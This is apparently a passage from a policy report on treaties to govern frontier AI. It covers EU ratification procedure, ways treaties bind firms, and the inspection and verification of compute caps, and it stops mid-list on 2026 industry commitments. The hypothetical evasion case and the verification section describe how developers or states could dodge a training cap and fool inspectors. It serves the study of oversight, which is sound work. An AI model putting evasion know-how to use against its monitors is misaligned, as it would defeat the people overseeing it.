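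Slovenia's parliament approved CETA in September, which left nine of the 27 EU states still to ratify it, according to the Slovenian news report *Državni zbor potrdil ratifikacijo trgovinskega sporazuma Ceta s Kanado*. N1's *Što je CETA* reports that the French Senate rejected the agreement in 2024 and that the French government has kept it from the lower house for fear of a final defeat. The EU is careful not to press its members. Canada's envoy told a Senate committee in Ottawa that Brussels had removed a line about ratification from a recent summit statement, according to CP24's *Brussels removed talk of ratifying Canada trade deal in EU summit text* (2026).

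CETA is less of a failure than this history suggests. The EU and Canada have applied more than 90% of it provisionally since September 2017, and their trade grew by about 80% between 2016 and 2025, according to N1. The parts not yet applied include investment protection and the court for investors, according to HillNotes' *Ratifying the Canada–European Union Comprehensive Economic and Trade Agreement* (2025). Exporters can do without those parts, but provisional application of a mixed AI treaty might cover the rules for companies and leave out the rules for armies and intelligence services.

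### Whether a frontier AI treaty would be mixed

The Council left the question open in April. In recital 8 of its decision, it noted that the EU would have to assess each future AI agreement by its specific features and that the member states should be able to continue playing a "direct and active role". But its reasoning about the AI convention can be applied to the three draft mandates on incidents, deployment and training.

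A treaty on sharing incident reports would overlap heavily with the AI Act, which already requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents. A treaty on examining models before public release would also overlap heavily, because the Act regulates what companies put on the market and requires them to evaluate these models. By the reasoning in recital 5, the EU should be able to conclude either treaty alone, as long as it covers only commercial AI.

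A cap on training is harder to classify. The AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, about half of what GPT-4 took, carries systemic risk. It gives the developer extra duties but doesn't forbid the training, and it doesn't cover most research before release. EU law therefore overlaps less with a training cap, and the EU might have only a shared competence, so ministers could choose between an EU-only and a mixed agreement. That could change if the EU passed its own law on large training runs. In 2022 the ministers based their mandate partly on "foreseeable future" rules because the AI Act was still a draft.

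Any of the three treaties would very probably be mixed if it covered what governments do with AI for their own security. The Council made the exclusion of national security one of the limits of the EU's position on the convention, and Option A shows what governments thought of covering national security when it was still in the draft. But a cap that left out security would let defence ministries take over the training it restricts. A stricter treaty is therefore more likely to need ratification by all 27 member states.

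Almost everything about frontier AI touches security, but this argument makes a treaty mixed only if the treaty governs the state's own security work. The Court of Justice has held that a government cannot escape EU law just by invoking national security, and ministers acknowledged this in the 2022 mandate. A limit on a commercial training run is still a rule for a company, even if governments adopt it because they fear cyberattacks. Some cases would be hard to classify because a single training run can serve both commercial and military customers. Mistral, a French developer, sells its models to businesses and also supplies the French armed forces.

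The EU could reduce the risk by splitting the subject between two treaties. After the Court clarified in 2017 which parts of a trade agreement with Singapore needed the member states' consent, the Commission put trade and investment protection into separate agreements, so that national parliaments could hold up only the one on investment. Similarly, an AI treaty on commercial training could enter into force for the EU while 27 parliaments considered a protocol on government training. But the United States and China would probably refuse to limit their companies while European defence ministries remained unrestricted, even if few of those ministries could afford a frontier training run. They might insist that the treaty and protocol take effect together, which would restore Wallonia's veto.

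### Other regional bodies

Euratom, the EU's sister organisation for civil nuclear energy, has the same members and institutions but follows an older procedure, set out in Article 101 of its 1957 treaty. The Commission negotiates under the Council's directives and concludes the agreement once the Council has approved it. It can conclude minor agreements on its own. Euratom agreements do not require Parliament's consent. In 2021 Parliament voted on the EU's post-Brexit trade and cooperation agreement with Britain, but not on Euratom's parallel agreement on nuclear energy.

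Mercosur is a South American trade bloc, ASEAN is an association of South-East Asian states, and the African Union is an organisation of all 55 African states. The table shows how each body usually handles agreements that create duties for its members.

| Body | Who gives the mandate | Who negotiates | Who consents | Who is bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Council, usually by qualified majority | Commission, or a negotiator for foreign and security policy | Parliament in most fields, then the Council; for mixed agreements, also every member state | The EU and all its members |
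| Euratom | Council | Commission, which also inspects private nuclear plants | Council, without Parliament | Euratom and all its members |
| Mercosur | Council of foreign and economy ministers, by consensus | Member governments together | Each national legislature | Mercosur, if it is a party, and the states that ratify |
| ASEAN | Leaders or ministers, by consensus | Member governments, often with one coordinating | Each state under its own rules | The states that ratify |
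| African Union | Assembly of heads of state and government | Officials and ministers of the member states, with help from the Union's staff | Each state under its own rules | The states that ratify |

The EU and Euratom are the only two of the five bodies in which a common institution can bind a government that voted against the agreement. The other three combine the mandate and much of the negotiation, but each state still consents for itself. Mercosur and the African Union have parliaments that can advise on a treaty but not block it. Mercosur reached a trade agreement with the EU after a quarter-century of talks, but each Mercosur member still had to ratify it separately. Argentina and Uruguay did so first, in February 2026.

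Separate consent can be slow, but it doesn't have to be. The African Union adopted a convention on cybersecurity and personal data in June 2014, which took nine years to get the fifteen ratifications it needed. The African Union's free trade agreement, adopted in March 2018, needed twenty-two and had them in little more than a year. The procedure was much the same in both cases, but governments wanted the trade agreement, and the heads of state had personally backed it.

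For an AI treaty, regional bodies could be most useful in the negotiation. A small African country can rarely send an expert on compute thresholds to Geneva, but the African Union could employ a few for all its members. The African Group in the pandemic talks showed that states without much industry can delay an agreement if they bargain together. They might do the same to get access to models or help with testing them.

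### Whether the world could copy the EU

Under a worldwide version of Article 218, the UN General Assembly would give mandates by qualified majority, an international AI agency would negotiate, and an assembly of legislators would consent for everyone.

The first problem is that the agency would have no outside party to negotiate with. The Commission negotiates for 27 states with an outsider, such as Canada. In a worldwide treaty, the United States and China would be among the members, and the agency would have to settle disagreements between members, as a conference chair does. The better comparison is with how EU countries change their own founding treaties, which they do without using Article 218. Every government must agree, and every state must ratify the change under its own constitution. Irish voters rejected the Lisbon Treaty in June 2008, and it could not enter into force until they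 approved it in a second referendum sixteen months later.

The proposal also assumes a body of shared law. Ministers could work out what the Commission should negotiate because the AI Act already existed, at least in draft, and applies in the same way in all 27 countries. No worldwide equivalent exists. A first treaty on incident reports could supply common definitions, and mutual recognition of safety evaluations, which Türkiye's foreign minister suggested in October, could supply common tests. Unlike EU law, neither would override national law. The best substitute is probably a rule that states pass their implementing laws before ratifying, as British governments already do by habit.

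A court like the EU's would be easier to copy on paper than in practice. The General Assembly can ask the International Court of Justice in The Hague for an advisory opinion on a draft treaty, but the opinion would not be binding and could be slow to arrive. The court took over two years to answer the Assembly's 2023 question about climate change. It can decide a dispute between states only if they have accepted its authority, and neither the United States nor China accepts it in general. The negotiating states could instead appoint a small panel of jurists to rule within weeks on whether a proposal falls within the mandate. Such a panel might have saved some time in the plastics talks, but it would work only while the main governments were willing to accept rulings against them. The World Trade Organization had a respected appeals body until the United States blocked new appointments to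 it, and since late 2019 that body has had too few judges to hear a case.

The parliament is the hardest of the three to replace. When the European Parliament rejected the SWIFT agreement, one vote decided for 27 countries, whose citizens had all elected its members. A world assembly has no such electorate. Even if it did, the US Constitution would still require the Senate or Congress to approve the treaty, so the assembly would add a veto without saving time. National legislatures will therefore have to give consent. They could do this better if they copied the European Parliament's right to information, for example by sending observers to the talks, as the US Senate did in 1985, and if they agreed to vote within a fixed period after signature.

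Even with all three substitutes, governments would have to accept being outvoted. EU members accept this because they vote often and on many subjects, so a government that loses on AI this month may win on farm subsidies the next. They would also lose a great deal by leaving. And they have kept unanimity for most of foreign policy and left national security to each state. If France will not let its neighbours outvote it on military AI, the United States seems unlikely to let the General Assembly do so.

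A defender of the EU model could reply that its members did not begin with all this either. In 1951 six countries gave a common authority power over their coal and steel industries, and created a court and a parliamentary assembly at the same time. Perhaps joint control of AI could start a wider union in the same way. But those six were neighbours with broadly similar outlooks, an American army nearby and a recent war that gave them a reason to unite. The United States and China regard each other as the main threat. A shared scare about AI might change that, but it would be reckless to plan on it.

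Any group of governments can copy some of the procedure without these foundations. It can write down its mandate, appoint a committee that the negotiator must consult, keep legislators informed and get a legal opinion before anyone signs. A smaller group could copy more, because it would have outsiders to bargain with. The thirty countries behind the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models could appoint one negotiator to deal with the United States and China, as Mercosur's members did with the European Union. Each country would still decide for itself whether to consent, as Mercosur's members do.

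Several members of that group belong to the EU and cannot make binding promises in fields where only the EU may do so. Ursula von der Leyen signed the Call for the Commission, but her signature does not authorize her to negotiate a treaty for those countries. She would need a mandate from the Council, and France, which did not sign the Call at its launch, also votes there.

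## How a treaty between states can bind firms

If a developer trains a model that an AI treaty forbids, the developer's government may have broken the treaty, but the developer probably hasn't broken any law unless a national law contains the same rule.

States could use a treaty to put duties on companies directly, but they seldom do. In 1998 France proposed that the new International Criminal Court should be able to try companies as well as people. Many governments at the conference did not hold such trials at home, and France withdrew the proposal. In some countries, including Switzerland, a ratified treaty becomes part of national law without a separate statute. Even so, the Council of Europe's AI convention would not directly bind private parties in Switzerland, according to *No Swiss AI Act*, a briefing by the law firm Bär & Karrer, and the government would have to amend Swiss law.

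The leading American case is *Medellín v. Texas* (2008). José Medellín, a Mexican citizen, was on death row in Texas, where the police had never told him that he could contact his consulate. In 2004 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States must reconsider his case and about fifty others, and President George W. Bush told the state courts to comply. The Supreme Court held, by six votes to three, that Texas did not have to. Under the UN Charter, each member "undertakes to comply" with the international court's decisions. The majority read this as a promise that the political branches would act later, not as an order to American judges. Congress had passed no law to carry out the promise, and the president could not make one alone. Texas executed Medellín that August, which put the United States in breach of its obligations.

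An AI treaty in which each party "undertakes to prevent" large training runs would have the same weakness. Even if the drafters wrote instead that no person may train a model above the cap, the United States would probably still need a statute to enforce the ban. American lawyers generally think that only Congress can create a federal crime, and the Senate often declares, when it consents to a treaty, that courts may not apply it directly. The statute also has to be clear about what it covers. In 2014 the Supreme Court threw out the conviction of a Pennsylvania woman who had put irritant chemicals on a rival's door handle. Prosecutors had charged her under the law that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention, and the majority did not believe Congress had meant the law to cover ordinary local assaults.

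Governments have found four main ways to make a state's treaty commitments bind firms. They differ in who pays when something goes wrong, who inspects, how a firm protects its trade secrets, and what happens if it moves to another country.

### A duty to regulate

The simplest method is to oblige each state to regulate its own companies. The Council of Europe's convention does this very loosely. Article 3(1)(b) requires each party to address the risks that private actors create with AI, either by applying the convention's main duties to them or by taking "other appropriate measures". Each party must declare its choice when it signs or ratifies, and can change the declaration at any time. The main duties apply in any case to firms acting on behalf of a public authority.

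This clause settled one of the hardest arguments of the negotiation, according to Hoxtell. The European Commission wanted the convention to cover companies by default and to let parties exempt them. The United States would accept binding rules only for public bodies and the firms working for them. Congress was still debating how to regulate AI, and President Biden's executive order applied largely to federal agencies, so the American delegates had little domestic law to build on. Canada, Japan and Britain sided with them. Civil society groups objected that most of the danger came from private companies. The Americans secured a free choice for each party on how to treat companies, but the Commission secured a requirement that each party declare its choice. Javadi, in *What the Council of Europe's new treaty tells us about global AI*, thinks the United States might otherwise have left the talks.

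Hoxtell calls the result an opt-in because a party has to volunteer its firms for the full duties, while Javadi calls it an opt-out because a party can avoid them. No party can opt out of dealing with risks from private actors altogether, but according to the Council of Europe's explanatory report (2024), a party need not pass new laws and may rely on voluntary measures. The report is not an authoritative interpretation, but if it is right, the United States could ratify the convention and present the agreement that executives signed with Trump in September as part of its compliance.

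Only three signatories, Norway, Ukraine and the EU, have declarations in the Dutch treaty database (Overheid.nl, *Kaderverdrag van de Raad van Europa over artificiële intelligentie en de mensenrechten*). Norway will apply the main duties to private actors, while Ukraine chose other appropriate measures. In its declaration, which the Council of the EU approved in April 2026, the EU promises to apply the main duties, through the AI Act, to private actors "placing on the market, making available and using" AI systems in the Union. That list does not include training, and the convention excludes most research. A developer could therefore probably train a very large model in the EU without coming under the convention, as long as it kept the model to itself and its tests did not threaten anyone's rights.

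Under this method, only the state is accountable to the other parties, and the firm is accountable to the state under whatever law that state has passed. National regulators inspect the firms, which keeps trade secrets fairly safe from foreigners, but other governments have to trust the regulators' findings. A firm that moves to another country comes under that country's rules. For example, if Norway and Ukraine both ratify the convention on their present terms, a firm that moved from Norway to Ukraine could become subject to other measures instead of the convention's full duties.

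A more precise duty can have real force. The 1997 convention against bribing foreign officials, negotiated at the OECD (a club of mostly rich countries), requires each party to make such bribery a crime and to hold companies responsible for it. The parties also examine each other's laws and prosecutions. In 2008 Siemens, the German engineering group, agreed to pay American and German authorities about $1.6 billion over bribes in many countries. The American authorities could act because Siemens had listed its shares in New York. An AI treaty could similarly require each party to act against any developer that sells its models in that party's territory, wherever the developer is based.

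### Sponsorship

A sponsoring state licenses a firm and is then responsible to other states for what the firm does. Article VI of the 1967 Outer Space Treaty makes each party responsible for its national activities in space, including those of private companies, which it must authorise and continue to supervise. This was a compromise with the Soviet Union, which had wanted to keep private firms out of space.

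Another convention, from 1972, makes the launching state pay for damage on the ground even if nobody was at fault. One rocket can have several launching states, because the term covers the state that launches it, the state that procures the launch, and the state whose territory or facility it uses. The victim's government can claim the whole sum from any of them. The United States passes part of this risk back to private launch companies by requiring them to carry insurance.

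Deep-sea mining uses a milder form of sponsorship. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea puts the minerals of the international seabed under the control of the International Seabed Authority. A company can explore for them only with a contract from the Authority and a state party as its sponsor. Nauru, a Pacific island state of about 12,000 people, agreed to sponsor a company and then worried that an accident might cost more than it could pay. It prompted the Authority to ask the Seabed Disputes Chamber, part of an international tribunal, what a sponsor is legally responsible for.

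The Chamber answered on 1 February 2011 that a sponsor owes due diligence. It must pass suitable laws, supervise the company and enforce the rules as well as it reasonably can, but it does not have to guarantee that the company will comply. A contract with the company is not enough. The standard is higher for riskier activities, and it can rise as knowledge improves. A sponsor must pay only if it failed in its own duties and the failure caused the damage. If it was diligent and the company cannot pay, the victims may get nothing, so the Chamber suggested a fund to compensate them. The Chamber also held rich and poor sponsors to the same standard, because companies might otherwise register wherever governments asked least of them.

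For AI, the choice between these two standards could affect which licences governments grant. Under due diligence, a government with a sound licensing system would be unlikely to owe compensation for an accident it could not have prevented. Under the stricter rule for rockets it would pay anyway, so it might refuse a licence that it would otherwise grant. People who want caution therefore have a reason to prefer the stricter rule, but many governments would refuse to sign a treaty that included it. Neither standard would secure compensation for a disaster that no state could afford.

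On the seabed, the sponsor supervises the company, and the Authority can also inspect the company's equipment. A company can mark its data as confidential, except for data the Authority needs to write environmental rules. Equipment designs stay secret even if the Authority needs them for that purpose. Sponsors of AI developers could divide information the same way, sharing the results of safety tests but not weights or code.

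The weak point of sponsorship is that a firm can seek a licence elsewhere. The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, held exploration contracts through subsidiaries that Nauru and Tonga sponsored. The Authority still had not agreed on rules for commercial mining, and in March 2025 the company announced it would apply to the United States instead. The United States has never joined the Law of the Sea convention, but a 1980 law lets it license seabed mining. On 24 April President Trump ordered officials to speed up such licences, and the company's American subsidiary applied five days later. In July the Authority's council ordered an inquiry into whether its contractors were meeting their obligations. In January 2026 the American regulator merged its procedures for exploration and mining, and the company filed a combined application.

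An American permit cannot give the company rights that the parties to the convention must recognise. The parties also have some power over its suppliers. Allseas, which operates the company's mining ship, is based in Switzerland, and a Japanese smelter has processed its minerals. Both countries are parties and could in principle forbid their firms to help. Suppliers of AI chips and of the machines that make them would be in a similar position.

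### International inspectors on private sites

When a treaty requires states to regulate their firms, other governments rely on what the home state tells them. The same is largely true when states sponsor firms. The parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention agreed to let international inspectors check what states report.

Each party first collects declarations from chemical companies that handle more than a set amount of certain chemicals. The threshold is one tonne a year for most chemicals on the convention's second list and 30 tonnes for those on the third, which have more ordinary industrial uses. The party passes the declarations to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which inspects some of the sites. Before the pandemic it made about 240 industrial inspections a year. A compute threshold could work in much the same way. Firms would declare every training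 run or data centre above it, and inspectors would check some of them.

A party can also demand a challenge inspection of any site in another party's territory, declared or not, and the host has no right to refuse. No party asked for one in the convention's first 25 years, probably because a mistaken accusation would embarrass the accuser and the accused party could make an accusation of its own in return.

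During a challenge inspection, the host can use what the convention calls managed access, which lets it remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers, and have the inspectors pick rooms at random instead of seeing them all. If it withholds something, it must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the inspectors in another way. A state can also refuse particular inspectors in advance, so the United States would not have to admit a Chinese national. An annex on confidentiality requires the OPCW to classify what it learns, and its staff sign secrecy agreements that last for five years after they leave. The OPCW is not liable if they leak, but an American company that loses a trade secret this way can sue its own government.

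American law complicates inspection because the Fourth Amendment protects businesses from unreasonable searches. Under the 1998 act that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention, officials first ask the owner for consent. The owner can refuse without giving a reason, and officials must then ask a judge for a warrant. A routine inspection needs an administrative warrant, which is fairly easy to get. A challenge inspection needs a criminal search warrant, which requires probable cause to believe that a crime has occurred. The Senate made these protections a condition of approving the convention. If a judge refused the warrant, the company could lawfully keep inspectors out, and the United States would be in breach of the convention. The act also lets the president refuse any inspection that may threaten national security, although the convention has no such exception. American developers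 and their government could expect the same terms in an AI treaty, and China would presumably want an exception of its own.

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state is liable to the other parties for violations, while companies and their staff face penalties under national law. Each party must also apply its criminal law to its citizens' conduct abroad. A company gains little by moving to another country, because 193 states are parties, and they may not trade the most dangerous chemicals, including those on the convention's second list, with the few states that are not parties.

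Some of this could transfer to AI quickly. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes inspectors who would visit data centres, count the AI chips and install cameras to make sure none were removed, all without needing to see a model. Checking what the chips compute is harder. Inspectors could repeat part of the declared work in a data centre that both sides trusted. Alternatively, governments could limit how fast data moves in and out of each group of chips. This would prevent the groups from being used together to train a large model efficiently, but they could still run models for users. Inspectors could check the limit without access to code.

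In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) identify six largely independent ways to check compliance. The three technical methods use security features in the chips, taps on the network between them, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three use whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They conclude that a determined state could probably evade the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress, but that whistleblower programmes could begin with relatively little preparation.

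Confidentiality also matters more for AI than for chemicals, because an inspector who steals a chemical recipe still needs a factory, while someone who copies a model's weights has the finished product. This favours methods that keep inspectors away from the weights. The taps and sensors also require care, since they could be used to steal a model.

### Direct authority over firms

An international body can also give orders directly to companies, if governments let it. In 1951, the six founders of the European Coal and Steel Community gave this power to its High Authority, whose nine members could not take instructions from any government. The High Authority could demand information from coal and steel firms, check their answers, charge them a levy and fine them. It could also require them to report investment plans in advance. Firms could appeal to the Community's court. National authorities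 enforced the fines and could check only that the decision to impose them was authentic.

In a "manifest crisis", the Community could also limit how much each firm produced, with the ministers' approval. The European Commission, which had taken over the High Authority's powers in 1967, declared such a crisis in steel in October 1980. It gave individual companies production quotas until 1988 and fined those that exceeded them. This may be the closest precedent for an international cap on private training runs. The steel quotas were easier to police than such a cap would be, because officials can count tonnes of steel, and they kept prices up, which suited many of the companies.

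Euratom can impose harsher sanctions. Its inspectors can enter civil nuclear plants at any time, see the records and talk to staff. If a company breaks the rules on nuclear material, the European Commission can warn it, withdraw financial or technical help, put it under outside administrators for up to four months, or take the material away. In 1990 the Commission put a fuel maker at Lingen in Germany under administration after it shipped enriched uranium to the United States by mistake. An AI agency with similar powers could appoint someone to run a careless laboratory for a while, or cut off its access to chips.

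The European Commission has had its own powers over developers since 2 August 2026, under the AI Act. The Act is a law, not a treaty, but the Union passed it under powers that EU countries gave it by treaty. The Commission can demand documents from the provider of a general-purpose model. It can also evaluate the model itself or have independent experts do so, with access to the source code if necessary. It can tell the provider to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Officials must protect trade secrets.

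The firm itself is liable under these systems, and its government cannot protect it by passing a weak law. Moving the head office does not help much under the AI Act, because a provider in California that puts a model on the European market has the same duties as one in Paris. It must also appoint a representative in the EU. The provider has to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model's training will pass 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which may be before training ends. But the Act does not cap training, and a developer that keeps a model off the European market is largely outside the Commission's powers.

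### One firm, three countries

Suppose Arvonia belongs to a treaty that caps training runs at 10²⁷ FLOP. One of Arvonia's two developers rents a data centre in a second country, Belmora, and trains a model there with 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. It then copies the weights to a third country, Caldia, and serves users around the world from there. Caldia is also a party to the treaty, and Belmora may or may not be.

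The effect of a duty to regulate depends on what each state has to regulate. If the duty covers only training on a party's own territory, only Belmora is responsible, and no state is responsible if Belmora has not joined. The treaty could extend Arvonia's duty to what its companies do abroad, which international law allows. The developer might then set up a subsidiary in Belmora, which would legally be a Belmoran company, so the duty would also have to cover any company that an Arvonian firm controls. Caldia has no training to regulate, so it would have to act only if the treaty also banned serving a model whose training had broken the cap.

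Sponsorship makes it easier to find someone responsible. Under a rule like the one for rockets, Arvonia would be liable because its developer ordered the run. Belmora would also be liable if it were a party, because it hosted the run. A victim could claim everything from Arvonia, which could then ask Belmora for a share. Under the seabed standard, Arvonia might owe nothing if it had passed good laws and supervised the developer as well as it could from abroad. If Belmora were outside the treaty, it could also offer the developer its own licence, as the United States has offered seabed miners.

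International inspectors could enter the data centre only if Belmora were a party. Otherwise they could inspect only the developer's offices in Arvonia and the finished model in Caldia, and the model alone would not prove a violation. A common estimate of the computation used in training is six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) times the number of training tokens (small pieces of text or other data). By this estimate, a model with 10¹² parameters would have reached the cap at about 1.7 × 10¹⁴ tokens. The inspectors could count the parameters in Caldia, but they could not read the number of tokens directly from the weights, so they would need the training records or an engineer in Arvonia who was willing to talk.

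A body with direct authority could fine the developer, collect the money in Arvonia, and order it to stop serving the model from Caldia. It would need wider jurisdiction than the Coal and Steel Community, which governed firms that produced coal or steel on its members' territory. If its powers covered only models offered in the member countries' market, like the Commission's powers over AI, it could keep the model from users in those countries, but the developer could keep serving everyone else. The developer might need only days to move the model from Caldia to a country outside the treaty, because it would just have to copy the weights to suitable computers.

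The developer could also split the 3 × 10²⁷ run evenly over data centres in four countries. Each government would then see 7.5 × 10²⁶, which is below the cap. So the cap would have to apply to the model, not the site, and the governments would have to add up their figures. Scher and Thiergart warn that training across many sites could make even fairly small data centres useful for a forbidden run, so they would rather track chips from the factory than search for hidden data centres.

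Combining the methods would close most of these gaps. Arvonia could answer for every company its firms control, Belmora could admit inspectors, and Caldia could refuse to host a model without proof of how the developer trained it. If Belmora stayed outside, the parties could copy the chemical trade ban by refusing to sell it AI chips. That threat would be serious for most countries but much weaker against the United States, where the leading AI chips are designed and much of the world's computing power is located.

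### If a government takes over the developer

The legal position changes if Arvonia's government takes over the developer, though buying it might not be enough. Under the general law of state responsibility, ownership alone does not make a company's acts the state's, but they become the state's if the company exercises governmental authority or acts on the government's instructions. If the developer became part of a ministry, its training run in Belmora would be Arvonia's own act, and Arvonia could not defend itself by saying it had supervised the developer carefully.

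Under the Council of Europe's convention, the main duties apply to a developer working under contract for a public authority, without any declaration. The explanatory report gives public procurement as an example, so the rule may already cover some work by private developers. But government contract work could fall outside the convention altogether if it concerned national defence.

The other methods have similar limits. Euratom's safeguards exclude material intended for defence, and the AI Act excludes purely military and national security uses. A fine would lose most of its deterrent effect if the taxpayer paid it, and foreign courts might treat a state laboratory as immune. The Chemical Weapons Convention suits this case better because it covers military sites as well as private ones. In the United States, state ownership would remove the need for a warrant when a private owner refuses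 inspectors entry. But the developer's trade secrets would have become state secrets, and the president could use the national security exception.

Cheating would probably also be harder to detect. Scher and Thiergart assume that governments will play a major part in AI development and that a state trying to hide a violation will have ample resources. A private developer that trained a forbidden model in secret would have to deceive its own government, some of its staff and perhaps its investors. Arvonia's government could classify the project, threaten whistleblowers with prison and tell its intelligence service to mislead the inspectors. If it wanted to comply, however, it would find that easier too, because it could order a training run to stop.

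## What part firms may take in making the treaty

A firm cannot be a party to a treaty between states, but governments can give it a role in making one. In the International Labour Organization, employers vote on treaties. Under the ozone treaties, company experts advise the governments that vote. In most other talks, firms can only watch and lobby. The parties to the tobacco convention try to keep the industry out altogether.

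### From a vote to exclusion

The International Labour Organization (ILO) adopts treaties on working conditions. Each of its 187 member states sends four delegates to the annual conference, two for the government, one for employers and one for workers. They vote individually, so an employers' delegate can oppose her own government. A treaty needs two-thirds of the votes. Governments have half, so they can't adopt one alone. Employers have a quarter, so they can block one only if more than a sixth of the governments join them.

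After the vote, each government must put the treaty before its own lawmakers, normally within a year, and employers have no vote on ratification. In 1996 the conference adopted a treaty on people who work from home, although the employers' group did not support it. Fewer than twenty states have ratified it.

This arrangement would be hard to copy for frontier AI. An employers' delegate usually speaks for thousands of firms, and a workers' delegate is there to argue the other side. Most countries have no frontier developer to fill the employers' seat, and it isn't obvious who would speak for everyone else. The industry is also divided. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Nvidia's, Jensen Huang, have been on opposite sides all year over China and open-source AI.

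The Montreal Protocol, which limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, gives company experts influence without a vote. Its parties must review the limits at least every four years, and panels of experts supply much of the technical information. Many of these experts work for companies that make or use the chemicals. They report which substitutes work and how much the substitutes cost, and the governments decide. In 1992, the parties moved the end of production of halon, a gas for putting out fires, in rich countries from 2000 to 1994, after fire-protection specialists had found that users could give up most new halon sooner than planned.

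Some of those companies had a commercial reason to be candid, because a firm with a substitute to sell wants rules that create a market for it. AI developers have no similar reason to report that a lower cap on training is feasible. Companies that sell safety testing might have one, but they would also have reasons to exaggerate. The closest existing body is the UN's scientific panel on AI, which allows no more than two of its forty members to share an affiliation.

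The tobacco convention goes furthest in the other direction. Article 5.3 requires governments to protect their tobacco policies from the industry's "commercial and other vested interests". Guidelines from 2008 advise them to meet companies only when strictly necessary, to do so openly, and to keep industry employees off their delegations. Governments had good reason for this, because internal documents released in American lawsuits had shown that tobacco companies worked for years to undermine the World Health Organization. In 2014 the parties refused observer status even to Interpol, the police organisation, which had accepted money from Philip Morris International. But it is hard for a government to exclude a company it runs, and China's delegation has included officials from its state tobacco monopoly.

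An equally strict rule for AI would exclude many of the people who understand the technology, because university researchers and independent evaluators often depend on developers for money, computing power or access to models. The guidelines are also based on the premise that the tobacco industry's interests can never be reconciled with public health. A similar premise is less plausible for AI, since most governments want to use it.

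### Two industries and two weapons treaties

Lobbying by firms can help or hurt a treaty. Chemical companies supported the Chemical Weapons Convention, which now lets inspectors into their plants. In September 1989 industry representatives met negotiators in Canberra and backed a ban on chemical weapons. Companies let governments practise inspections at working plants, and their experts advised delegations on protecting trade secrets. In 1997 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, whose members owned more than 90% of American capacity for basic industrial chemicals, lobbied the US Senate to consent to the convention.

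The association had a strong commercial motive. It estimated that American companies could lose about $600 million a year in exports if the United States stayed out, because the convention limits trade with countries that have not joined. Companies also wanted to distance themselves from poison gas.

The best evidence that chemical firms mattered is in the text of the Chemical Weapons Convention, where the rules on confidentiality and managed access dealt with their main worries. Their effect on the outcome is harder to measure, because other things also favored a treaty. The Cold War was ending, Iraq had recently killed thousands of people with gas, and Congress had already ordered the army to destroy most of its chemical weapons. The Senate consented with seven votes more than the minimum, so industry lobbying could have decided the result, but so could President Clinton's concessions to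 Republican leaders.

The drug industry took the opposite position on biological weapons. The 1972 convention that bans them has no inspectors, and from 1995 its parties negotiated a protocol to add some. The Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America, the main trade association for American drug companies, opposed routine visits because it feared that inspectors could steal valuable information, including microbe strains used in production. In July 2001 the US government rejected the draft, partly because of the risk to confidential business information, and the talks collapsed.

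That reason shows that the companies' argument had reached the government, but not that it decided the matter. The new Bush administration distrusted several arms control treaties, and the Pentagon had secret biodefence work to protect. American officials also doubted that inspections could catch a cheat, since a small laboratory can grow a dangerous quantity of bacteria from a tiny sample. China, Iran and others were also disputing export controls with Western governments. Stronger support from the drug industry would have removed one obstacle, but the protocol might well have failed anyway.

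Frontier developers risk the same kind of loss as the drug companies, since a thief can copy a stolen model much as he can grow a stolen microbe. To win the kind of support that chemical companies gave, governments would probably need to offer developers something similar in return, such as access to the parties' markets and chips for those that accept inspection.

### Industry at the Council of Europe

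Firms were observers when the Council of Europe negotiated its AI convention. The European Parliament says 68 international representatives of civil society, academia and industry took part. Hoxtell gives Meta, Microsoft, IBM, the Spanish telecoms company Telefónica and the International Chamber of Commerce as examples from the private sector. A company or group without observer status could join only if all the member states agreed.

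The drafting group excluded observers and kept its papers confidential, so a trade association couldn't ask its members about them. Governments said secrecy made the talks faster and franker, and that earlier positions had leaked. They did send observers some drafts, but left little time to comment.

The companies mostly didn't mind. They wanted a narrow definition of AI, consistency with existing rules, and different duties for firms that build a system and firms that use one. According to Hoxtell, they saw early on that most governments wanted much the same. American companies expected no new rules from the treaty, and European ones would have to obey the AI Act anyway. Company attendance at the open sessions fell considerably after a full working draft appeared in July 2023.

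This is weak evidence that observer status keeps firms from influencing a treaty, because these firms had little at stake. A cap on training would cost them far more, and if they could not influence the drafters, they would lobby ministers and legislators at home. They can lobby even after the text is final. Apple and a Spanish digital trade association, for example, gave input to the members of the European Parliament who prepared Parliament's consent to the convention.

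### What developers promised in 2026

On 9 September OpenAI asked US lawmakers to adopt mandatory national safety rules. The request did not oblige OpenAI to follow such rules before they were adopted.

Three days later, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed three steps to slow the improvement of AI models so that safety work could catch up. First, companies would give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" to check safety practices and report incidents. Second, developers in democratic countries would agree on common standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance. Amodei committed Anthropic only to the first step. The evaluators were to get desks, badges and company laptops, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI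 Industry Needs to Slow Down* (2026). The step that might need a treaty is coordination with China, and no company can commit its government to that.

Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed the same day that the industry should pace itself, and he promised evaluators with the same access, as Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’* reports. Elon Musk of xAI wrote that Amodei was right. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither man endorsed the whole plan. They didn't say how much they would slow down, or when.

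The White House accord of 29 September has more signatures and more detail. President Trump signed it with leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Its subtitle is "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*. Each company promises to do four things:

- monitor its models during training and deployment for dangerous abilities, and make sure they do not hack other systems
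- have an internal team check that this monitoring works
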